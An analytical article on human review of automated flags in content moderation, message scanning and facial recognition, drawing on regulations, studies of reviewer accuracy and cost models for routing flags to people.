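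The Parliament's main amendment excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The regulation gives companies no basis for scanning these conversations, so reviewers will see no flags from them under its rules. Finding abuse there depends on user reports and ordinary police work. The exclusion may not last. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the Council accepted it for the temporary rules without committing itself in the negotiations on permanent ones.

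The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires human oversight of permitted message scanning and, "where necessary", human intervention. If a detector flags suspected abuse material not previously identified, or suspected solicitation of a child, a person must confirm the finding before the company reports it to the police or a child protection organisation.

This duty does not extend to known material. Companies detect such material by hash matching against images that an organisation has already verified, and they can report a match without anyone opening the file. There is a reasonable case for the distinction. A person has already judged the original image, whereas a classifier that looks for new material, or for grooming in a conversation, has to make a judgement of its own. But an earlier look at the original can't reveal that the match itself is wrong, and if someone added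 a harmless picture to the database by mistake, every copy of it will produce a match. (In the United States, whether an employee viewed the file can also affect whether the police need a warrant to open it.)

The text does not specify who confirms a finding, what training they need or which criteria they apply. Companies must publish the number and proportion of false positives for each technology, but not how often their reviewers wrongly confirmed a flag. The first figures are due by the end of January 2027.

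### Green's objection and a reply

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person who examines a flag will usually notice if it is wrong. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions that software makes alone, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

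Green argues that the evidence, including research on automation bias, suggests people can't do the checking these policies require. He also argues that a requirement that doesn't work is harmful. It creates a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool that it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

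The PNR judgment fits his account closely. Software that is wrong about at least five in six of the people it flags would be hard to defend on its own, and the Court relied on human review to find the scheme suitable. Within weeks, the digital rights network EDRi argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that if error rates above 80% are acceptable as long as somebody checks the results, there is no real limit on how bad the software may be. It also criticised the Court for ignoring confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already suspects. Verfassungsblog observed that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many.

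A defender of the judgment could argue that a review with stated criteria, written records and the power to overrule the machine is quite different from merely signing off on its results. Much of this argument is convincing. A reviewer who must find grounds for suspicion in the passenger's record is better placed than one who needs a reason to disagree with the software, because a flag without such grounds is rejected by default. Reviewers also evidently used their power to overrule, since they cleared most of the flags. And the judgment restricts the software itself, which answers Green's complaint that human oversight leaves the underlying tool untouched. The Court excluded self-learning systems partly because they would make review pointless, and it required units to revise their criteria regularly to reduce false positives. EDRi, despite its criticism, welcomed these limits.

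The reply doesn't provide the evidence Green asks for. Suppose two passenger information units each receive 600 flags, 100 of them correct. Both have written criteria and keep full records, and the reviewers at both confirm 90 of the correct flags. Reviewers at the first unit clear 95% of the wrong flags, so they pass on 115 people, 78% of whom are real suspects. Reviewers at the second clear 80%, so they pass on 190 people, 47% of whom are real suspects. The records would expose a unit that approved everything. They would also show that the second unit passes on more people than the first, but this could simply mean that it received more correct flags. To find out which unit reviews better, someone would have to establish the truth about a sample of the passengers. The Court made the scheme's suitability depend on the review functioning properly, but it did not require anyone to run that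 test.

Green's objection is harder to answer for the message-scanning regulation than for passenger data. A passenger information unit that merely signed off its matches would break the Court's rules. The message-scanning regulation requires "prior human confirmation" but sets no criteria or standard of suspicion for it, and doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons. An employee who glanced at a flagged conversation and clicked "confirm" could arguably satisfy it.

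## Deciding which flags reach a person

EU law requires an official to examine every automated match in air passenger data, but it lets a platform delete most posts without anyone looking at them first. The platform therefore has to choose which flags its reviewers will see. A common method is to act automatically on the items the detector scores highest, send those with middling scores to reviewers and take no action on the rest.

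### Where to put the boundaries

The best boundaries depend on the cost of acting wrongly on a harmless item, the cost of missing a violation and the cost of a review. Write p for the chance that an item is a violation. The expected costs are:

- acting automatically: (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong action
- leaving the item alone: p × the cost of a miss
- review: the cost of the reviewer's time, plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes

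The expected-cost rule is to pick whichever is cheapest for each item.

Suppose that we count a loss of 1 unit for the reviewer's time on each item, 10 for a miss and 20 for a wrongful removal. As in the earlier two-stage example, the reviewer confirms 90% of violations and clears 95% of wrong flags. The reviewer therefore misses 10% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of harmless items, so mistakes add an average loss of 1 unit per item in either case (10% × 10 or 5% × 20). With the reviewer's time included, the average loss per review is 2 units.

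| Chance of a violation | Act automatically | Leave alone | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.5 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 30% | 14 | 3 | 2 | Review |
| 70% | 6 | 7 | 2 | Review |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5 | 2 | Act automatically |

Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 20% and 90%. If the reviewer never made mistakes, this range would widen to 10% to 95%. If the total expected loss from a review exceeded about 6.7 units, review would never be the best choice, and the platform would do best to remove items with p above 67% and leave the rest up.

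When a wrong action would do enough harm, a person should review every flag before anyone acts on it, even if the system is rarely wrong. About 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts identify the right person, but force policy requires an officer to check each one. If officers reliably caught the mistakes, they would prevent about one wrongful stop for every 200 alerts they checked, so checking would be worthwhile whenever preventing a wrongful stop matters more than the time spent on 200 checks.

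The platform pays the reviewers, while users lose posts that are wrongly removed and other people suffer the abuse that stays up. A company that considers only its own expenses will probably review fewer flags than one that also considers these harms. A regulator can fine a company for abuse it misses, but the company may respond by removing more posts automatically instead of hiring reviewers.

The rule also needs the probability that a post is a violation, and a detector's score often isn't that probability. For example, only 40% of the posts that score 0.9 might be violations. A platform can estimate the probability at each score by having people label a sample of posts with that score. It has to repeat this from time to time, because the probability at a given score usually falls when violations become rarer.

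### Fixed thresholds and ranked queues

With fixed thresholds, the number of items in the middle band rises and falls with what people post. After a riot or an election, the review queue may be twice its usual length, and posts spread while they wait for review. The alternative is to rank the items and have reviewers work down the list until their shift ends. This keeps the workload steady, but whether anyone reviews a post then depends partly on what else people posted that day.

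Ranking only by score puts near-certain violations first, though a reviewer adds least there if the software could safely act alone. Under the cost rule, the platform should rank items by how much a review saves compared with the better automatic choice. In the table, a review saves 4 units at 70% and 1 unit at 30%, but wastes 1 unit at 95%.

A post's likely audience also matters. If a post will reach so many people that a miss does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the platform should start reviewing at about a 2% chance of a violation instead of 20%. The upper boundary for review also falls, from 90% to 62%, because reviewers wrongly clear one violation in ten and each of those mistakes now does more harm. But wrongly removing a widely read post may do more harm too. If that harm also rises tenfold, the platform should review posts between 11% and 94.5%.

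### Learning to defer

A middle band sends people the cases that are difficult for the detector, but these may be difficult for people too. In *learning to defer*, developers train a model to hand over the cases that people judge better than it does. Training requires a set of items with the correct answers and reviewers' decisions. If the model decides an item itself, it is penalised for any mistake it makes. If it hands the item over, it is penalised for any mistake the reviewer made and for the reviewer's time. Minimising the total penalty trains the model to defer only when the reviewer's advantage outweighs the penalty for their time.

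Suppose a model correctly judges 70% of posts that quote a slur to condemn it and 70% of posts that use a new coded insult. Reviewers judge 95% of the quotations correctly but only 65% of the coded insults. With 1,000 posts of each kind, sending everything to reviewers produces 400 mistakes. A model that has learned to defer would send reviewers the quotations and classify the coded insults itself, which produces 350 mistakes with half the reviewing. It might also defer on posts it judges with 90% accuracy, if reviewers are 99% accurate on them.

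The training data are hard to get. A platform has reviewers' decisions mostly for items its old system sent them, so it must also have them review a random sample of the rest. It needs correct answers from a better source than those reviewers. The model learns from reviewers' past performance, so its predictions may be less accurate after a change of policy or staff. If the model sends reviewers only hard cases, they may do worse than they did on the mixture in the training data.

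### What happened to hateful tweets

All of these methods work better when the detector's scores separate violations from harmless posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured how well available detectors do this on ordinary tweets and how much hate speech Twitter removed.

One study sampled 540,000 original tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. The tweets covered eight languages and, in separate samples, four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the majority label was used. Only attacks on a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, counted as hateful. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled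 hateful. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate.

Averaged across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. That comes to roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day, about 11,000 of them violent.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Twitter's data didn't show whether the platform or the user had deleted a tweet, so 20.4% is an upper limit on the share Twitter removed. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's doing, explain 8.6%. Even the suspensions may have had little to do with hate, because Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who hadn't.

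Other factors being equal, scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was too small to distinguish from zero. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the random samples in the eight languages included only 60 violent tweets. Hateful tweets with more early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) were, if anything, less likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

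Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, so the five months span two managements. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the earlier management because they expect most removals to happen within weeks of posting.

The researchers also ran publicly available hate speech detectors on the tweets. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were offensive but not hateful, as were 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Others quoted hate speech without endorsing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a large language model, found much of the hate speech but with very low precision. The test may be a little unfair to GPT-5.1, because its instructions defined hate speech more broadly than the annotators' policy did, including "subtle or implicit negativity". The researchers also didn't adapt any of the detectors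 to their data, and a platform's own systems can use information about the account and the conversation.

The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. At the average base rate, roughly one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful. That is far too few to justify automatic removal, but a reviewer would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

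### A simulated review queue

Everything so far in the Twitter study is a measurement. To estimate what reviewers could achieve with such a ranking, Tonneau and colleagues ran a simulation, in which nobody reviewed or removed anything. It used the real tweets, labels and detector scores, but the reviewers' work was a set of assumptions:

- Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day.
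- Three moderators read each tweet independently, so one moderator's day covers about 267 tweets.
- Moderators start with the tweets that have the highest detector score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus early engagement.
- They recognise every hateful tweet they read, and the platform removes it before more people see it.

To estimate staffing, the researchers used the moderator numbers that the company reported for autumn 2023. They assumed that 31% of these moderators handled hate speech, because hate speech made up 31% of manual decisions in 2024.

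At these staffing levels, the simulated reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with known moderator numbers. The last column of the table below is simulated, and the others are measured. Average precision measures how well the best detector ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate, which is 0.003 if 0.3% of tweets are hateful.

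| Language | Base rate | Average precision | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Exposure prevented at reported staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 20% | Meaningful |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 23% | Staffing unknown |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 18% | Near zero |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 22% | Near zero |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 16% | Meaningful |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 26% | Meaningful |
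| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 24% | Staffing unknown |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 9% | Near zero |

Detection alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. The detector ranked Spanish and Portuguese tweets better than English or German ones, but there were too few moderators for the number of tweets. In Arabic, both the ranking and the staffing were poor. About 1,000 moderators would prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. (The measured columns are rough, since each language's random sample held only between 32 and 181 hateful tweets.)

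The researchers then priced the work at $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about $66 million a year, or 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Doing the same in German would cost about $21 million, and covering all eight languages would cost about $400 million, or 7.9% of revenue. Having reviewers check 80% of all hateful tweets, including those hardly anyone sees, would cost about twice as much.

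Tonneau and colleagues call these cost estimates conservative. They are conservative in assuming three readers per tweet, since the same queue would cost a third as much with one. But other assumptions make the results too favourable. Real reviewers miss things, and the study's own trained annotators often disagreed. An hourly wage doesn't cover training, supervision or counselling. The simulation also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measures success by that same engagement, which has already happened by the time the tweets are ranked. This early engagement is a proxy for later engagement, and if it is an imperfect predictor, a real queue would prevent less engagement than the simulation estimates.

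The ranking formula also gives a score of zero to any tweet that has no engagement after ten minutes, whatever it contains. About two-thirds of the hateful tweets scored zero for this reason. Reviewing them last hardly affects the exposure figure, but a threat can frighten the person it names even if nobody engages with it.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The scam figures support this conclusion, since Twitter evidently could act against some kinds of content when it chose to. The Spanish and Portuguese results also support it. Their argument that moderation is affordable is weaker because they compare its cost with the largest possible fines, which are 10% of global turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act and were €50 million under a German law of the time. A company that expects a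 much smaller fine, or none, may still find it cheaper not to hire the moderators. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

### Meta's move from people to machines

While this research points to a shortage of reviewers, Meta has been giving more of their work to software. By early 2025 it was using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). This moved posts from the middle of the three bands to the bottom one. In January 2025, though, Meta had seemed to be moving away from automation when Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, blamed automated scanning for "too many mistakes", as quoted in the same article. Meta then limited its proactive scanning mainly to severe violations.

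Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, whose staff review posts for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta intends the software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. It plans to have people keep making the highest-stakes decisions, such as reports to law enforcement. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods.

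By June, AI was doing 50% of Meta's content review and its share would grow by the end of the year, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a target above 90%. That target applies to the review workload for specific content formats, although the two headlines refer to staff and to content moderation as a whole. People used to do this work after the first automated scan. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes the change as sending requests for human review to language models instead.

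Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, go further in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper on measuring moderation. They write that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" within a defined scope unless the law requires human review or oversight, and that people now mostly measure the quality of those decisions instead of making them. They present this as a general description of moderation and give no figures for Meta. If this is accurate, the law now largely determines where the middle band still exists.

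### The arguments over the move

The most obvious argument for the move is the volume of content. Even the Twitter simulation, which covered only hate speech, needed far more moderators than Twitter had. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. They can also combine signals that a reviewer might dismiss as harmless on their own. In one of Meta's tests, the software recognised an account takeover from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

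Another argument is consistency, since software can apply the same standard to every post, while trained people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. But a software error can affect posts everywhere at once. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

Automation can also spare reviewers from disturbing material. EFF, which is otherwise critical of automated moderation, calls this the primary benefit of automation, because the work is often poorly paid and devastating to reviewers' mental health. It adds that the people who train the models see much the same material, so automation shifts some of the harm to them.

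EFF objects to the move, arguing that software has trouble with language, culture and context, so it removes too much legitimate speech and does so unequally. It works worst in languages with little training data. Detectors in the Twitter study also did particularly badly in non-European languages. Meta's wider language coverage doesn't answer this objection by itself, since a system can operate in a language without classifying content in it accurately. EFF also cites a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much evidence of serious crimes automated removals destroy.

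Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their measurements support this for the public detectors they tested, but Meta's systems are different and may be much better. Meta reports that in early tests its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Its announcements give neither the sample sizes nor the underlying error rates, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

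Meta's regular reports don't show whether people or software make more accurate decisions either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since the January changes, but Social Media Today, a trade news site, pointed out that a company that removes much less content will make fewer mistakes. Precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, is a better measure, because halving the removals at random would halve the mistakes but leave precision unchanged. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was wrong. These figures combine decisions by people and by software, so they can't be used to compare the two.

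The same report credits language models with reducing the share of Facebook content views that involve nudity or sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% within six months. However, Meta had said in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI to measure how common violations are, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring rather than from the new systems.

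## How accurate reviewers are

The worked examples so far use an invented reviewer who confirms 90% of correct flags and clears 95% of wrong ones. Researchers have measured people on several kinds of review task, and many did much worse.

### Picking a face from a list

Australian passport officers use face recognition software to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with a database of over a million photographs and shows the officer the most similar faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people can tell whether any of these faces is the applicant's.

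Each list in the test had eight faces. Half the lists included an earlier passport photograph of the applicant, and the others contained only lookalikes. Participants had 18 seconds to choose the matching face or say that there was no match.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

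A participant who always answered "absent" would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. The passport officers who use this software check about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than untrained people, and years in the job made no difference. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners, who have more training and study suspected fraud in detail, picked the wrong face less often than the others, but they were just as likely to answer "absent" when the applicant was on the list. Their score of 69% is rough because only seven took part. The test was easier than the job in one respect, because perhaps one real application in 400 is fraudulent and people tend to miss what they rarely see.

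Reviewers still make face-matching errors when they see the person in the flesh. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers checked photo cards against the people carrying them and wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

### Why software makes the comparison harder

Software that searches a million faces finds the few strangers who look most like the applicant, so the reviewer gets some of the hardest comparisons in the database. In an older experiment, which used ten-face line-ups put together by people, participants made mistakes only 30% of the time. The higher error rate in the passport test is partly due to the years between the passport photographs. But participants in that test also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant, where ageing can't be the reason, so White and colleagues attribute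 those mistakes to the lookalikes.

A larger database contains closer lookalikes, and better software is better at finding them. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which newer algorithms made reviewers worse both at finding the right face and at rejecting lists that didn't include it. In another study, longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches. The search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan returned a list of 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

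Police sometimes put the software's best match in a photo line-up and show it to a witness. Argueta and colleagues tested this with line-ups that included the closest match who was not the culprit, drawn from databases of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. Larger databases made participants more likely to identify the wrong person and more confident about it. A witness's choice may not be independent evidence, because the resemblance that produced a false match can also mislead the witness.

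### Harder mistakes at strict thresholds

Live facial recognition usually gives the reviewer one pair of faces instead of a list. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of good-quality photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar, and three showed the same person. The researchers didn't tell the volunteers the algorithm's results.

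The volunteers cleared fewer of the algorithm's false matches when the matches had passed a stricter threshold. At the loosest settings, where the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, they wrongly accepted 8.5% of its false matches, a clearing rate of 91.5%. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21%, a clearing rate of 79%. They recognised only 67% of the true matches. A confirmation from the invented reviewer in the earlier odds calculation multiplied the odds that a flag was correct by 18. A confirmation from these volunteers would multiply them by about eight at the loosest settings and about three at the strictest.

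Figures from Edakoth and colleagues show that the share of mistakes reviewers missed more than doubled at the strict settings, which the paper incorrectly describes as detection rates falling by more than half. The paper also warns that strict settings increase risks in law enforcement, but a threshold a hundred times stricter produces one-hundredth as many false matches. Even if reviewers miss two and a half times as large a share of them, the number that gets past both the threshold and the reviewer falls roughly fortyfold. The strict setting is still safer for people who might be wrongly matched, although the reviewer contributes less to that safety.

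The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly match about three faces in a million. Because the software compares each face with the whole watchlist, the error rate per comparison is much lower than any in this test, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse at such settings. Officers have some advantages over the volunteers, including training and the chance to look at the actual person.

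The choice of algorithm also affects how accurate reviewers are. At the strictest settings, the volunteers wrongly accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force that compares products only by their technical error rates won't notice this difference.

### What specialists can do

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good with faces without any training. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave seven of them the passport list test. They averaged 76%, compared with the examiners' 69%, but the groups are too small to establish a difference.

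A larger comparison used 20 difficult pairs from an international proficiency test for forensic scientists. A participant's score is the chance that they rate a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing gives 50%.

| Group | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 106 | 76.2% |
| Face recognition algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
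| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as teams | 19 | 97.4% |

Most of the novices were Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces.

The examiners and super-recognisers scored about the same, but the examiners took an average of 8.7 hours over the 20 pairs, or 26 minutes per pair, while the super-recognisers took just over an hour in total. Almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors, and they answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time. In a separate timed test, examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds per pair, and did better only when they had 30. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody walking past a camera may not have 30 seconds.

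Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers for urgent work such as surveillance, because further investigation can often correct their false matches quickly. In live facial recognition, however, that investigation may be the police stop.

### Spotting deepfakes

A reviewer may be able to add very little by looking at a video or image that a detector has flagged as a deepfake (AI-generated media made to look real). *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), whose preprint title began *As good as chance*, combined the results of 56 papers.

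People do somewhat better with help. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, a later meta-analysis limited to faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. They advise caution about what this means in practice.

Suppose a reviewer is right 62.2% of the time about both real and fake faces, and 40% of the flags they receive are correct. Of the flags the reviewer confirms, only 52% will be correct, and the reviewer will wrongly clear 38% of the fakes that the detector caught. Review is hardly worthwhile at that level of accuracy. The literature searches by Diel and colleagues ended in October 2024, and generators have improved since, so reviewers may well do worse on current material than those results suggest.

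These experiments mostly test what people can tell from the media alone. A reviewer who can find the original photograph or ask the person shown has much better evidence.

### Agreement between moderators

Researchers often measure whether moderators agree with each other because whether a post is hate speech, unlike whether two photographs show the same person, depends on how people apply a written rule. The annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately, even though they all worked from the same policy.

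A simple percentage can overstate how well reviewers agree. Suppose two moderators read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 50 as violations, but only 25 posts are marked by both. They agree on 95% of the posts, mostly because both pass 925 of them, but each passes half of the posts the other marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In this example, the moderators would agree on 90.5% of the posts by chance, and kappa is 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

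Disagreement limits how accurate moderators can be. If two moderators disagree on 20% of posts and each post has one right answer, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But perfect agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two moderators who remove every post containing a slur will agree on all of those posts, and both will be wrong whenever someone quotes a slur to condemn it. Training that makes moderators more consistent may therefore not make them more accurate.

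Comparisons between moderators and language models run into the same difficulty. If the moderators' labels count as the truth, a model is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The model will match the labels on only 86% of posts, so it will seem less accurate than the moderators even though it is more accurate. The Twitter study's test of GPT-5.1, with its mismatched definitions of hate speech, had a similar weakness. Meta's claim that its AI makes over 60% fewer mistakes than its review teams also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. A fairer test would have specialists judge each post with plenty of time and context, without knowing what the moderators or the model had decided.

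### When a majority of three helps

An organisation can also ask several reviewers and follow the majority. If three people each have a chance p of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If three reviewers judge a post independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. At 50% the majority does no better than one reviewer, and below 50% it does worse. For example, if each reviewer is right only 20% of the time about a certain kind of post, the majority is right 10.4% of the time.

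The table below uses the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 violating posts in a million, where the detector correctly flags 900 posts and wrongly flags 9,990. Each reviewer is assumed to confirm 90% of the correct flags. The "independent errors" columns assume reviewers clear 95% of wrong flags. The "lookalikes" columns assume one wrong flag in ten is a lookalike, which each reviewer clears only 20% of the time.

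| Arrangement | Violations caught | Harmless posts removed, independent errors | Precision | Harmless posts removed, lookalikes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81% | 500 | 62% | 1,250 | 39% |
| Two who must agree | 73% | 25 | 97% | 660 | 52% |
| Majority of three | 87% | 72 | 92% | 960 | 48% |

If reviewers' errors are independent, a majority vote of three catches more violations than a single reviewer and removes far fewer harmless posts. Requiring two people to agree, as the AI Act will for some face matches, removes even fewer harmless posts but misses more violations. Lookalikes take away most of the gain in precision. Users who post them also fare worse under a majority vote, which wrongly upholds flags on about 895 lookalikes, compared with about 800 for a single reviewer.

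Sending a third reviewer only the flags on which the first two disagree leads to the same decisions as having all three read every flag. If reviewers' errors are independent, the first two disagree on about one flag in ten, so the platform pays for about 2.1 readings per flag instead of three.

In the proficiency test, forensic laboratories with teams of two to seven people beat individual examiners by six points. When Towler and colleagues averaged the independent ratings of two or three specialists, accuracy generally rose. Averages that included both people and algorithms nearly always did better than averages of people alone. On photographs of different people, examiners and super-recognisers tended to find the same pairs similar, but people and algorithms tended to disagree. Adding an algorithm therefore adds a judgement with different weaknesses, which adding a third person may not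 do.

### People and AI together

A person and an AI system working together do not reliably perform better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

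On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the pattern with the same AI accuracy throughout:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
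|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

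These averages are compatible with the proficiency test because the studies combined human and AI judgments differently. Towler and colleagues averaged ratings that people and algorithms had made separately. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is also how most review of flags works. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the difference.

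Someone planning a review stage should therefore compare how well the reviewers and the detector judge the flagged items. A reviewer doesn't need to be very good to improve on a detector when only 8.3% of its flags are correct, but a mediocre reviewer can do more harm than good when nearly every flag is correct. If officers had judged the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 as accurately as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers judged faces at the strictest settings, they would have dismissed about eight of the ten false alerts and about 680 of the correct ones.

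Real officers probably do much better. The volunteers' same-person pairs were difficult, and most of the pairs they saw showed different people, which may have made them too ready to say "different". The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, while a force might accept some missed matches to avoid a wrongful stop. Still, the calculation shows why a force should measure how many correct alerts its officers reject as well as how many false ones they catch.

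### School alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

In November 2023 the public schools in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle, a program that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use and bullying. In its first few weeks Gaggle produced 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts to school staff after human review, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Nine were urgent. The district's older keyword filter produced 546,572 detections over the same period, so Gaggle was far more selective.

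A school board member said that some of the non-urgent alerts were just for college essays in which students wrote about their struggles. Another alert, for threatening language in a student's email account, led to a brief lockdown at a high school before officials decided that nobody had made a threat. The superintendent believed that other alerts had saved students' lives.

These alerts came from a process that already included human review. Lawrence Public Schools told families that "trained safety experts" worked alongside the AI. According to The Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025), students who later sued the district allege that Gaggle's contractors did the initial review. *Beyond the Classroom*, a post on a Northwestern University law journal's site, relays criticism that Gaggle expects low-paid contract reviewers to process hundreds of incidents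 an hour. Even at 200 an hour, a reviewer would have only 18 seconds for each incident.

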